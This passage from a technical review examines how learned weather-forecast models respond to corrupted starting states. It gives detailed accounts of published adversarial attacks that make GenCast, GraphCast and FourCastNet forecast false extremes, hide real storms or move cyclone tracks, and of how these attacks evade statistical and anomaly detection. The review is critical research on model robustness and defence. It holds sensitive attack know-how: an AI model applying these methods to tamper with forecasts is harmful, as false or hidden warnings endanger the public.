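The same paper mentions a gradient study of cyclone Xynthia, which hit western France in 2010. The learned model's 36-hour forecast was sensitive to changes in the starting state in much the same places that a physics-based adjoint model identified. If that holds generally, a faulty observation would damage a learned forecast most where a meteorologist would expect.

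Vonich and Hakim at first thought their changes to the starting state had mainly corrected errors in ERA5, because Pangu-Weather's forecast of the heatwave improved by a similar amount from the same altered state. Later work weakened this interpretation. In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) ran eight learned models from that state and from one produced by another group, and the accuracy varied widely. They also ran 1,000 forecasts with NeuralGCM and found that quite different starting states could lead to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that some starting states may give accurate forecasts because their errors cancel the model's own.

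In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) altered GraphCast's starting states for 732 start times, which reduced its ten-day error by 86% on average. When they gave the same altered states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its average error was 21%, on day 4. They also kept the original ERA5 starting states and slightly adjusted GraphCast's weights for each forecast, which reduced error about as much as altering the starting states.

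To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, the researchers adjusted the starting state and GraphCast's weights together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. With its weights also adjusted, GraphCast's forecasts were about as good as before. Much of the apparent correction to ERA5 was therefore compensating for faults in GraphCast.

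An accidental error in the analysis can add to a model's own bias or offset it, so a test on one learned model is a weak guide to how another would respond to the same bad data.

Small, fine-grained errors in the starting state barely affect GraphCast's forecasts, because the model removes such noise in its first step. For the same reason, the optimisation that Vonich and Hakim used to alter starting states did little to limit this noise, so they had to add a penalty to keep it out.

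### Larger faults

Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, tested much larger faults. They added random noise to every input value, with a standard deviation equal to the variable's own. For two-metre temperature, which varies widely between the poles and the tropics, that is roughly 20 K at each grid point. Quality control would never let errors that large into an analysis across the whole globe, so these tests show how models fail with extreme input errors rather than how they handle the errors they would ordinarily face.

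Each noisy run was compared with a clean run of the same model. In models that tolerated the noise, the difference between the two runs over the first ten days fell as the model filtered out the noise, then rose as the forecasts developed different weather.

| Fault in the starting state | Repaired or mostly filtered out | Kept or amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of one standard deviation | Aurora and SFNO produce realistic weather; Pangu-Weather reduces the noise but settles into unrealistic fields | AIFS and GraphCast fields are badly disturbed; DLESyM, a small model, quickly amplifies the noise |
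| Noise of ten standard deviations | Aurora, and Pangu-Weather after a longer delay; the AIFS error levels off | SFNO diverges rapidly |
| Spatially structured noise, or a picture of a cat (Aurora only) | Aurora returns to realistic weather | |
| Corrupted land-sea mask, soil type and terrain height (Aurora only) | | The forecast degenerates |
| Weather of 1 January with the date of 1 June (Aurora and AIFS) | | Both move towards June weather within days |

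The AIFS result may not apply to the version now in service, because Lehmann and colleagues cite ECMWF's 2024 description of the model. Their runs also lasted up to two years, and some models that became unstable in them are accurate over the ten days that forecasters use them for. GraphCast and the AIFS tend to add too much fine detail in long runs even from a clean start, which may be why they perform badly with noise.

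Lehmann and colleagues traced Aurora's failure with corrupted terrain to its training. A smaller version that they trained without the land-sea mask, soil type and terrain height was stable and could still filter out noise. A network trained with those fields, which never change during training, comes to depend on them. The AIFS produced false rain because it had similarly learned to depend on soil moisture.

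The size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect. Aurora recovered from random temperature noise of about 20 K, while a systematic shift in one soil variable was enough to make the AIFS forecast false rain. These are different models, but random noise is easy to filter out because it has no pattern, whereas a shift across a whole region looks like a real signal.

The wrong-date experiment is the closest to an ordinary processing mistake. The temperatures, winds and pressures were all from January and only the date was set to June, yet both models' forecasts for East Asia reached June temperatures within days. The date was correct in every training example, so the networks had no examples from which to learn to discount it.

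Forecasters would quickly notice June temperatures in January, but errors are harder to notice when a model turns a faulty starting state into realistic weather. Aurora and SFNO can do this even with pure noise. When Lehmann and colleagues started them from five different noise fields, each run developed its own weather, which varied about as much at the surface as real weather does. If a fault wiped out much of the real information in the starting state, Aurora could still produce a normal-looking map, and a forecaster would need another model or the next observations to discover the error.

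## Can small, deliberate input changes make a learned model forecast a false disaster?

An accidental error will almost never match the pattern that a model amplifies most, but anyone with a copy of the model can calculate that pattern. Vonich and Hakim used gradients to find changes to a starting state that brought a ten-day forecast closer to the weather that followed. The same calculation works for any other target, including weather that will never happen. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change calculated to push a model towards a chosen wrong result.

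*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for the EU's Destination Earth programme, describes a famous early example from image recognition, in which changes invisible to people made networks misclassify pictures. It compares the method with training, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights until its error on fixed past data is small. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the model produces the desired output. This normally requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights.

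The main study of such an attack on a weather model is by Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They made GenCast, Google DeepMind's learned ensemble model, forecast storms, heat and torrential rain that never occurred. They perturbed GenCast's initial conditions, which were gridded ERA5 states, rather than observations. An attacker who tampered with observations would first have to get the changes through data assimilation.

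### Why tiny changes can add up

Suppose the forecast wind over a city responds in proportion to a small change in any input value. If someone changes all the values at random, the effects mostly cancel, because about as many of them raise the wind as lower it. An attacker who knows the gradient can choose the sign of every change so that it raises the wind, and make the changes larger where the wind is more sensitive. For $n$ input values and the same overall size of change,

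$$\frac{\text{effect of the best-chosen change}}{\text{typical effect of a random change}} = \sqrt{n}$$

Imgrund and colleagues attacked a version of GenCast that starts from two states with more than 5 million values each. The square root of 10 million is about 3,200. The real advantage is smaller, because they set a separate limit on the changes to each variable and because GenCast's response stops being proportional to the changes long before its forecast contains a false hurricane. But even if only one variable at one height mattered, the square root of its 65,160 grid points would still give a factor of 255.

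In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), adding up to 10% random noise to the starting state generally left the forecast hurricane's structure and track intact. A deliberately chosen pattern of the same size could have a very different effect.

### The attacker's goal as an optimisation problem

Like the AIFS, GenCast starts from two states and feeds each prediction into the next step, but its steps are 12 hours long. The attacker looks for changes $\delta_t$ and $\delta_{t-1}$ to the two starting states that solve

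$$\min_{\delta_t,\,\delta_{t-1}} A\big(f(X_t+\delta_t,\;X_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $X_t$ and $X_{t-1}$ are the starting states, $f$ is the forecast for a chosen time, and $A$ is a score that falls as the forecast gets closer to the attacker's goal. In one example from Imgrund and colleagues, the goal is a false gale over London, and the score is minus the lowest wind speed at any grid point between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east. That box has six points on a one-degree grid, and the attacker needs strong wind at all six to get a low score.

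For each variable, the changes must average zero over the globe, so the attacker can't warm the whole planet, and their standard deviation must not exceed a limit $\epsilon$. The second condition limits the overall size of the change but not its size at each grid point. An attacker who put all the change in a variable into 1% of the grid points could make it ten times as large there as if it were spread evenly over the globe.

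The attacker also has to finish the calculation before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using GenCast's own forecast from earlier states in place of that analysis, but give no figures for how much this would weaken the attack.

### Getting a gradient from a diffusion model

Many learned models produce each forecast step in one pass through the network, so backpropagation gives the gradient easily. GenCast, a diffusion model, starts each 12-hour step with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the two previous states, until a weather map is left. Imgrund and colleagues count 40 stages per step, so a two-day forecast, which has four steps, takes 160. Backpropagation has to keep track of the intermediate results of all of them, which takes too much computation to be practical. During training, Google avoided this problem by optimizing the network on one stage at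 a time.

Randomness adds to the difficulty. Two GenCast forecasts from the same starting state differ because they begin with different noise, so a change that strengthens the wind in one run may do little in another. The noisiest denoising stages can change the forecast substantially, while the last ones make only minor adjustments. Earlier attacks on diffusion models, designed for image generators and robots, calculate the gradient at one randomly chosen stage, so the gradient varies greatly from one attempt to the next.

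Imgrund and colleagues replaced the full sequence with a short one that takes one stage from the noisier half and one from the cleaner half, which cut a two-day forecast from 160 stages to 8. They recalculated the gradient 50 times with fresh noise, adjusting the perturbation each time and scaling it back whenever it exceeded the limit. They measured the result as the median of five GenCast forecasts. When they used a single stage instead, the attack kept 72% of its effect on temperature, 59% on wind and 34% on rain.

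### How large the changes were

Imgrund and colleagues express the size of the perturbation as an increase in noise, which they cap at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. The 0.25% is the rise in a different quantity, not the size of the added noise relative to the background error.

Every analysis already contains some error. If that error has a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker adds an independent change with standard deviation $\epsilon$, the variances add up:

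$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma^2 + \epsilon^2$$

Imgrund and colleagues use this formula in the slides for their talk. If the total standard deviation rises by 0.25%, from $\sigma$ to $1.0025\,\sigma$, then

$$\epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{1.0025^2-1} \approx 0.071\,\sigma$$

The added noise is therefore about 7% of the background error, or 28 times as much as a literal reading suggests. Another group's rerun, described in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026), set the limit at 0.07 "in normalized units, following the original implementation". This matches the 7% figure if the units are multiples of the background error.

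To estimate the background error, Imgrund and colleagues compared GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with ERA5 and averaged the variance over the globe. If the background error in temperature is 1 K, the largest allowed perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.07 K, which is still much smaller than the error of an ordinary field thermometer. The correction matters mainly for judging how much of the input an attacker would have to control.

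### False extremes in 100 cities

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas, including Suez, Leipzig, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. For each, they picked a random time in 2022, a year outside GenCast's training data. They altered the model's starting state two days before that time, trying separately to raise the forecast wind, temperature and 12-hour rainfall. They tested limits on the size of the alterations from 0.02% to 0.25%.

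They describe an extreme as a value in the top 1% for its location, but their thresholds are much stricter. For each grid point, they found the largest departure from the seasonal normal in every year, took the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima, and averaged it over the globe. With only decades of data, each grid point's 99th percentile is close to the local record. Ueyama and colleagues calculated a rain threshold in the same way and got 0.06668, or about 67 mm in 12 hours if the unit is metres, as is usual for ERA5 rainfall. Only 219 events worldwide exceeded it in 2022.

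| Rise in total noise | Added noise as a share of background error | Average effect two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 0.05% | About 3% | Rain passes the extreme threshold |
| About 0.08% | About 4% | Wind and temperature pass theirs |
| 0.25%, the largest allowed | About 7% | Wind up 30.7 m/s, temperature up 24.6 °C, rain up 221 mm in 12 hours |

Hurricane-force wind begins at about 33 m/s, so the largest perturbations can turn a forecast of a breezy day into one of hurricane-force wind. They also produce implausible forecasts. For example, adding 24.6 °C to a 30 °C afternoon in Ho Chi Minh City gives a temperature close to the highest ever measured on Earth. A forecast just past the threshold would be more convincing, and it takes about half as much added noise.

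The two earlier attacks that Imgrund and colleagues tried for comparison never reached the thresholds for wind or rain within the limit, and only one reached the threshold for temperature. Places farther from the equator needed somewhat larger perturbations. Imgrund and colleagues suggest this may be because the grid points get closer together towards the poles, but the perturbations stayed within the limit at every latitude.

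All these results come from one model at one-degree resolution. The full GenCast uses a quarter-degree grid with about 16 times as many points, giving an attacker more values to change, though the finer detail might also change how the model responds. Google has since developed another ensemble model, FGN, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) evaluates against GenCast as a baseline.

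### Hiding a real disaster

An attacker could do more harm by removing a real storm from the forecast than by inventing one. Imgrund and colleagues tried to remove three past events from forecasts by altering the starting states two and a half days before each peak, within the 0.25% limit.

Cyclone Amphan brought floods to India and Bangladesh in May 2020. GenCast correctly predicted heavy rain, but after the perturbation it forecast none in the target region. In the altered forecast, the storm plausibly dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before it reached land.

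For the European heatwave of 2006, they targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but the forecast heat disappeared from neighbouring regions too. The attack overshot, and the model forecast 5–10 °C around the North Sea during the heatwave. They suggest an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers lowered the forecast wind at the true landfall near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The attack targeted only the wind, but the storm's centre, which they located by its low pressure, also moved to the new landfall. GenCast had learned that strong winds and low pressure go together, so it forecast a whole storm in the wrong place.

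According to *GenCast* (2023), the model was trained on data from 1979 to 2018, which include Katrina and the 2006 heatwave. Its unaltered forecasts of those two events may therefore be better than its forecasts of a new event would be. Amphan came after the training period. Three selected cases also can't show how often an attempt to hide a disaster would succeed.

Ueyama and colleagues tested the GenCast attack more broadly, on the 219 extreme rain events of 2022, as a comparison for their own method, which is meant to find ways of weakening real rainstorms. They let the attack change only temperature and wind in a single state, 12 hours before the rain. The attack reduced the rain more than their own method did, and nearly eliminated it in the examples they show.

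However, the forecasts looked wrong. In cases from India and Mozambique, the rain vanished without any increase nearby, although the moisture should have gone somewhere. The attack also distorted the forecast for the rest of the world more than Ueyama and colleagues' own method, which moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas. By contrast, the end of Amphan was believable, possibly because that altered forecast had two and a half days to develop instead of 12 hours. Ueyama and colleagues were also trying to show that their own perturbations are more realistic, and they restricted the attack to fit their purpose.

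### Would a statistical test notice?

Ordinary quality control looks for natural errors, so Imgrund and colleagues tried a check they considered much stronger. They assumed a defender who knows that the errors in the analysis are normally distributed and knows their constant standard deviation $\sigma$ exactly. A chi-square test for variance adds up the squared errors, each divided by $\sigma^2$. For $n$ unaltered values the sum should be close to $n$, and a much larger sum indicates added noise.

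For each target, Imgrund and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme forecast and calculated the chance that the test would detect it. The chance was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The two earlier attacks need far larger perturbations, which the test would detect more than 95% of the time, except for one attack on temperature, which it would detect 46% of the time. They conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

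Some of their assumptions make the defender's task look much easier than it is. Real analysis errors vary with the place and the weather, and centres know their size only roughly. A defender who misjudged $\sigma$ by 0.25% would make a mistake as large as the biggest attack. The test also needs the errors themselves, the differences between the analysis and the true atmosphere, which nobody knows. Errors at neighbouring grid points are usually similar, so millions of them contain far less evidence than the same number of independent errors would.

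Other choices favour the attacker. The test measures only the amount of noise, although a computed perturbation also has a highly organised pattern. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not force the changes to obey physical relations, such as the one between wind and pressure, and that checking those relations might detect the changes better. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack's changes had unrealistic profiles across variables and heights, which also suggests that a defender could look for more than extra noise.

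The detection rates also depend on how many values the defender combines and what false-alarm rate the defender accepts on clean states. Imgrund and colleagues report neither figure. The test flags altered states at least as often as clean ones, so its false-alarm rate can be no higher than the 0.20% detection rate for rain. The table shows what the test would achieve at a false-alarm rate of 0.2% if all the errors were independent.

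| Rise in total noise | Chance of detection using one variable at one height (65,160 values) | Chance using 5 million values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 0.25% | 2% | More than 99.9% |

Under these ideal conditions, a defender who combined evidence from the whole state would almost certainly detect the largest perturbations. The published rates of about 3% and 0.2% are for attacks that barely reach the extreme threshold, not for those that added 30.7 m/s of wind or 221 mm of rain.

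The rates also support the larger interpretation of the noise limit. If the added noise were only 0.08% of the background error, it would raise the variance by less than one part in a million. The test would then flag altered states no more often than clean ones, and the rates for wind and rain would be the same.

### "Less than 0.1% of the measurements"

In their experiments, Imgrund and colleagues limited the standard deviation of a perturbation spread over the whole grid. Within that limit, every value in both starting states could change. They claim that their attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite, but that figure appears to come from the noise scale, on which a rise of about 0.08% is enough to produce a false extreme. They did not test an attack that changes only 0.1% of the values, which would be about 5,000 of the 5 million in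 each state.

Their link to one satellite is a rough estimate. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so they assume that each accounts on average for roughly 1% of the total observation error, and they set the limit at 0.25% to be cautious. With the corrected arithmetic, the added variance is 0.5% of the natural variance, still below 1%.

But a satellite's share of the error doesn't determine how far someone controlling it could move each value on the grid. That depends on how much weight assimilation gives its readings at each place and on which variables they affect. In their poster, Imgrund and colleagues go further than the paper and claim that one satellite can "reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast". None of their experiments used satellite data.

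Their results do support the narrower claim that someone who can change GenCast's whole starting state can make it forecast an extreme event in a chosen city two days later, with changes much smaller than the normal uncertainty of the analysis.

### What else an attacker would need

The attack takes little computation. In the simpler set-up of Ueyama and colleagues, it took 14.1 seconds per event. The weights are also easy to get at present, because many leading models are public. Imgrund and colleagues have published their code and begun a disclosure process with GenCast's developers.

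The same attack on a physics-based model is possible in principle, but Mahendran and colleagues judge it too costly and time-consuming to be feasible. Gradients for physics-based models are available only through adjoint models, which have the limits described earlier.

Timing is a harder problem for the attacker. GenCast can start a new forecast every 12 hours, so three more forecasts would start between the altered one and the false storm. Unless the attacker also altered their starting states, the storm would probably disappear from the next forecast, and users would see the outlook change suddenly. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to keep altering the inputs, but suggest that this might help, because each analysis is partly based on the previous one and the attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer period. In their experiments, they altered the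 input for only one forecast start.

Mahendran and colleagues know of no such attack on a weather model outside theoretical settings. They think that a state might tamper with its own weather satellites, but that any attacker would need considerable expertise and sustained effort.

An attacker without the model's weights would have to estimate the gradient by trying many inputs. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 tries, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days on a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours. They consider it more practical to train a copy of the model on its published forecasts and compute the perturbation on the copy. This works only if a perturbation computed on one model also misleads another. They did not test whether it does.

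## Are other learned models open to the same kind of attack?

In principle, anyone with a learned model's weights can attack it this way, and for most models the gradient is easier to calculate than for GenCast. Other groups have altered the forecasts of GraphCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet and a small research model called CLCRN. Nearly all of these attacks changed the forecast, but some missed their targets, and in one study the input changes were much larger than the published figures suggest.

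### A false forecast for one place

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to change the forecast at one place and leave the rest of the map alone. An attacker with a stake in crop prices, for example, might want a false forecast of heavy rain over a farming region and nowhere else. The target is a copy of the original forecast in which the temperature at one spot is 9–10 K higher or lower, with the change fading out over nearby hours and, in the global tests, nearby grid cells. The attack adjusts the input to bring the model's forecast as close as possible to this target.

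The two models tested were CLCRN and a version of FourCastNet retrained for the study. CLCRN forecasts daily temperature or rain over North America on a one-degree grid, using the previous 12 days to predict the next 12. The retrained FourCastNet has a global grid with points about 600 km apart and uses three days of a single variable to predict that variable for the next three days. The published FourCastNet takes 20 variables at one moment on a quarter-degree grid, so the retrained version has little in common with it beyond the network design.

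To hide the changes, FABLE splits the input into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform. For two neighbouring temperatures of 10 °C and 12 °C, the coarse component is their average, 11 °C, and the fine component is their difference, 2 °C. Raising the difference to 3 °C gives 9.5 °C and 12.5 °C without changing the average. FABLE penalises changes to the finest components least, so much of the alteration consists of small ups and downs that cancel out between neighbours.

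In the global temperature test, FABLE changed the input by 0.009 standard deviations (about 0.18 K) on average, but a single input value could change by up to 2.5 standard deviations (more than 50 K). Outside the target area, the forecast changed by only about 0.02 K on average.

FABLE's remaining error at the target was nearly five times that of ALA, an earlier attack that Deng and colleagues adapted for comparison, but ALA changed the input more than twice as much. The comparison doesn't include an unattacked forecast, so it is unclear how much of the requested shift either attack achieved.

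Rain was harder to attack. FABLE's remaining error at the target was 69.4, compared with 69.0 for an attack that tried random noise and kept the best result. The lowest error from any method was 63.0. Many targets may have been unreachable, because Deng and colleagues drew the false rain amounts from a range up to the highest value in their data.

### FourCastNet with and without limits

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked the full FourCastNet. They altered a starting state from 2018 to try to make the model's one-day forecast look like the weather five days ahead. With no limit on the changes, the forecast temperatures were closer to this target than to the next day's real weather.

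They considered this attack impractical because a meteorologist would readily notice the altered data, so they changed only the temperature two metres above the ground and penalised extreme values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. The resulting forecast was much like the one from the unrestricted attack.

Arif and colleagues then confined the changes to a box around South America. The forecast changed there and stayed the same elsewhere, but it did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes in information from surrounding regions, which dilutes a local change.

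Arif and colleagues measure stealth by comparing the total size of each perturbation with that of random noise of 0.3 standard deviations, which FourCastNet's developers had found to do little harm. The perturbation was 0.565 times as large as the noise in the worldwide temperature attack and 0.105 times as large in the South American one.

The comparison is misleading, because the noise covers all 20 variables everywhere, while the perturbations are concentrated in a small share of the input. If a perturbation covers a fraction $f$ of the values, its typical size where it applies is

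$$\frac{0.3 \times \text{ratio}}{\sqrt{f}}$$

One variable out of 20 gives $f = 0.05$ and a typical change of 0.76 standard deviations. The South American box covers 60,000 of the grid's roughly one million points, also for one variable, so $f$ is about 0.003 and the typical change is 0.59 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 21 K, as in the global data used for FABLE, these changes are about 16 K and 12 K. Errors that large would be easy to see on a temperature map, even if they varied smoothly.

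### Moving a cyclone

Forecasters often get cyclone tracks from software that searches the forecast maps. One such program, TempestExtremes, looks for a pressure minimum with a warm core above it, then links successive positions into a track if the winds are strong enough for long enough. These are yes-or-no rules, so an attacker can't calculate a gradient through them.

Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, solved this by training a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes. Cyclones occupy fewer than one grid point in 10,000, so a network could be right almost everywhere without finding any. They therefore enlarged each cyclone position into a small disc for training. They then used the network to calculate how to alter a forecast so that TempestExtremes would draw a different track. In their example, the altered forecast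 shows Hurricane Irene heading towards a coast full of oil refineries, which would leave the US East Coast unprepared.

Cyc-Attack mainly alters the forecast that GraphCast has already produced. Deng and colleagues count a false track as successful if at least half its points lie within two degrees of the intended ones. By that measure, 56% of the false tracks succeeded in three-day forecasts, and 75% succeeded in nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major storms. When the method of the GenCast attack was adapted to the same task, the success rates were 30% and 10%, respectively.

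These results show that someone able to edit forecast files could mislead the tracking software. They show little about GraphCast, because the changes came after the model had finished, so the same method could alter a physics-based forecast.

Deng and colleagues also tried to make GraphCast produce one of their altered forecasts by changing its starting states. The storm's real track disappeared from the forecast, but only part of the false track appeared. They used a standard attack without adapting it to the task, and describe the result as a demonstration of feasibility. They call the storm Hurricane Delta but date the case from 26 October 2020, more than two weeks after Delta reached Louisiana, so the name or the date is probably wrong.

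In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked the operational version of GraphCast at its full quarter-degree resolution to generate synthetic cyclones for research. They could control the cyclones' tracks by changing the starting state. However, the cyclones lacked realistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces), and the attack made GraphCast's already blurred forecasts blurrier.

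Training on squared error causes the usual blurring. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second is equally likely to be at either of two neighbouring points. A forecast that puts the full wind at one point and none at the other has an expected squared error of 900. Forecasting 15 metres per second at both points halves the error to 450, so training favours the blurred forecast even though that wind pattern will not occur.

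Froelich and Engelke also attacked a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep small-scale detail. This version normally represents such detail much better, but the attack worsened its blurring too. Moving a storm in the forecast could therefore also weaken it substantially, which would make the attack better suited to hiding a disaster than to inventing one. The Geneva team's abstract gives no wind speeds, so the size of this effect is unknown.

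### Comparing the results

In the table, SD stands for the standard deviation of a variable over all places and times.

| Study and model | Grid | Lead time | What the attack alters | Size of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues, GenCast | 1° | 2 days | Whole starting state | About 7% of the background error | False extremes in chosen cities |
| Deng and colleagues (FABLE), retrained FourCastNet | 5.6° | 30–36 hours | One variable worldwide, over three days | Average 0.009 SD for temperature; limit 2.5 SD | Forecast moves towards a 9–10 K shift at one place |
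| Deng and colleagues (FABLE), CLCRN | 1° | 5–6 days | One variable over North America, over 12 days | Average 0.014 SD for temperature, 0.045 SD for rain | Temperature moves towards its target; rain gets no closer than with random noise |
| Arif and colleagues, FourCastNet | 0.25° | 1 day | Two-metre temperature worldwide | About 0.76 SD | Forecast resembles the false target |
| Arif and colleagues, FourCastNet | 0.25° | 1 day | Two-metre temperature around South America | About 0.59 SD | Forecast changes there but misses the target |
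| Deng and colleagues (Cyc-Attack), GraphCast | 1° | Up to 3 and 9.5 days | Finished forecast | Average 0.0003 SD or less; limit 10 SD | 56% and 75% of false tracks succeed |
| Deng and colleagues (Cyc-Attack), GraphCast | 1° | Up to 9.5 days | Starting states, one storm | No figure | Real track vanishes; false one appears in part |
| Froelich and Engelke, GraphCast | 0.25° | No figure | Starting state | No figure | Tracks move; storms are blurred |

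The published sizes of the changes are not comparable. Some are averages over every value, including the many that hardly change, while others describe only the altered area. They are also expressed relative to different quantities, such as the background error, which is around 1 K for temperature, or the standard deviation over the globe, which is around 20 K. In kelvin, the largest GenCast perturbation is about 0.07 K, FABLE's average change is 0.18 K and the worldwide FourCastNet perturbation is 16 K. Only the GenCast attack clearly stays within the ordinary uncertainty of an analysis.

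The effects are also hard to rank because the studies measure them differently. Imgrund and colleagues checked whether forecasts passed a threshold for extreme weather in 100 cities. FABLE's scores measure the distance from a chosen target, and Cyc-Attack's success rate is based on cyclone tracks. Arif and colleagues show maps for their target but give no success rate. The coarse grids make comparison harder too, since a grid with points 600 km apart can barely represent a cyclone.

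### What counts as realistic

In FABLE, an altered input counts as realistic if it stays close to the original and if neighbouring places and successive times resemble each other about as much as before. Each test uses a single variable, so the altered input cannot violate relations between variables. Deng and colleagues leave physical consistency across several variables for future work.

Changing one variable alone can make a state less physical, although Arif and colleagues treat changing few variables, over a small area and without jumps, as signs of realism. Air normally cools by about 10 K between the ground and 1.5 km up, and it overturns if the drop exceeds about 15 K. If an attacker warms only the air near the ground by 16 K, the drop becomes 26 K. A simple check of the vertical profile would flag such a state if the warming covered a whole region.

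Cyc-Attack treats a forecast as realistic if its track does not zigzag and there are few changes far from the track. Froelich and Engelke apply a more demanding test, based on gradients, which the altered forecasts fail.

None of these studies reports testing whether a meteorologist would notice the altered fields. The closest substitute is automatic anomaly detection, which FABLE and Cyc-Attack both tested. In FABLE's tests, Isolation Forest caught 95% of the altered inputs, but only 65% of the inputs it flagged were altered. If the test had equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, Isolation Forest also flagged about half of the clean ones, which makes it useless as an alarm. A second method, based on principal components, rarely raised false alarms but caught only 7% of the altered inputs.

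The altered cyclone forecasts were much easier to detect. Three methods each caught 84–87% of them, and at least 98% of the forecasts they flagged had been altered. Tightening the limit on each change from 10 to 0.3 standard deviations cut Isolation Forest's detection rate to 11%, but another method still caught 82%. The tighter limit also reduced the success rate of the false tracks for the ten major storms from 75% to 14%. Attackers therefore have to give up some effect to avoid detection, and this trade-off is steeper for cyclones than the average change of 0.0003 standard deviations suggests.

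Ueyama and colleagues found that the GenCast attack's largest changes to temperature and wind were high in the atmosphere, whereas extreme rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. They also compared GenCast's internal values during attacked forecasts with those produced by genuine reanalysis data. The two sets of values diverged sharply in the later denoising steps, even outside the target region.

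A stronger test would run a physics-based model from the altered state. Ueyama and colleagues have not done this, and they explain that it is difficult because wind, temperature and pressure must be in balance at the start. A perturbation that ignores this balance may decay quickly instead of growing. If it decayed, the attack would depend on a fault in the learned model. If the false storm also grew in the physics-based model, forecasters would lose one of their best ways to spot the deception.

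### Attacks without the model's weights

Every attack on a starting state described so far used the target model's weights. An attacker without them could compute a perturbation on a public model and hope that it also works on the target.

Ueyama and colleagues computed changes to temperature and wind on GenCast that were meant to remove heavy rain from the forecast 12 hours ahead, then added them to the same starting state in GraphCast. The GenCast attack also reduced GraphCast's rain in the Indian and Brazilian cases, but not enough in the third case, a typhoon in Japan. Their own, smoother method worked in India and Brazil and partly in Japan.

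Three examples cannot establish a success rate, and the conditions favoured transfer. Google DeepMind built both models and trained them on ERA5, and the forecast covered only half a day. Perturbations may transfer less well between models that differ more. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey of attacks on other kinds of neural network, concludes that transfer depends mainly on how similar the models or their data are. It also finds that attacks aimed at one particular wrong result transfer less well than attacks that only need to cause some error, so an attack meant to produce a false storm over a chosen city may be harder to transfer.

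Vonich and Hakim's work also suggests that an attack designed for one model may be less effective against another. They used gradients to alter starting states in ways that improved GraphCast's forecasts, but the same changes helped Pangu-Weather much less. An attacker would use the same kind of gradient. However, most learned weather models are trained on ERA5, so they may share more weaknesses than networks trained on unrelated data.

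An attacker can also train an imitation of the secret model. Cyc-Attack did this for TempestExtremes, and attacks developed on the imitation worked on the original even though the imitation found only 81% of the cyclone positions in testing. However, TempestExtremes follows a few fixed rules and uses only four fields, so it is far easier to copy than a global weather model.

No published study appears to have attacked ECMWF's AIFS or any weather model whose weights were actually secret. NOAA's AIGFS is more closely related to the models already tested, because its developers fine-tuned it from GraphCast. Froelich and Engelke's results suggest that fine-tuning alone does not stop an attacker from moving a cyclone in the forecast, but they attacked a different fine-tuned version.

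### Where the attacks enter the forecasting chain

All these experiments alter gridded data. Most change the forecast model's initial state, after data assimilation would have finished, while Cyc-Attack mainly changes the forecast itself. The published descriptions can obscure this. Arif and colleagues describe their attack as targeting data collection, and cite a 2014 cyberattack on NOAA that compromised four websites and interrupted satellite image feeds. Deng and colleagues call the gridded values in FABLE "weather observations", and Imgrund and colleagues call their altered states "adversarial observations".

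In the experiments, however, the attacker writes the chosen values directly into the grid. None of the studies describes altering a station report, balloon sounding or satellite measurement and then passing it through quality control and data assimilation.

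## Would an attack survive data assimilation?

An attacker who can reach only the instruments can change the analysis only indirectly, by altering readings so that they pass quality control and data assimilation turns them into the pattern the attacker wants.

Comparing the analysis from genuine readings with the one from altered readings gives a simple relation:

$$\delta x_a = K\,\delta y$$

Here $\delta y$ is the vector of changes to the readings, $\delta x_a$ is the vector of resulting changes to the analysis, and $K$ is the weighting matrix from the analysis formula. The relation holds if $H$ is linear and quality control treats every reading as it did before the changes.

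The published attacks calculate a harmful $\delta x_a$ but not the observations that would produce it. An attacker who controls 1,000 readings can produce only combinations of 1,000 patterns, while GenCast's two starting states together contain more than 10 million values, so the attacker usually can't reproduce the calculated perturbation exactly.

However, the attacker may not need an exact copy. If $g$ is the gradient, which gives the change in the false storm for a small change in each grid value, the effect of the altered readings on the storm is

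$$g^T\delta x_a = (K^Tg)^T\delta y$$

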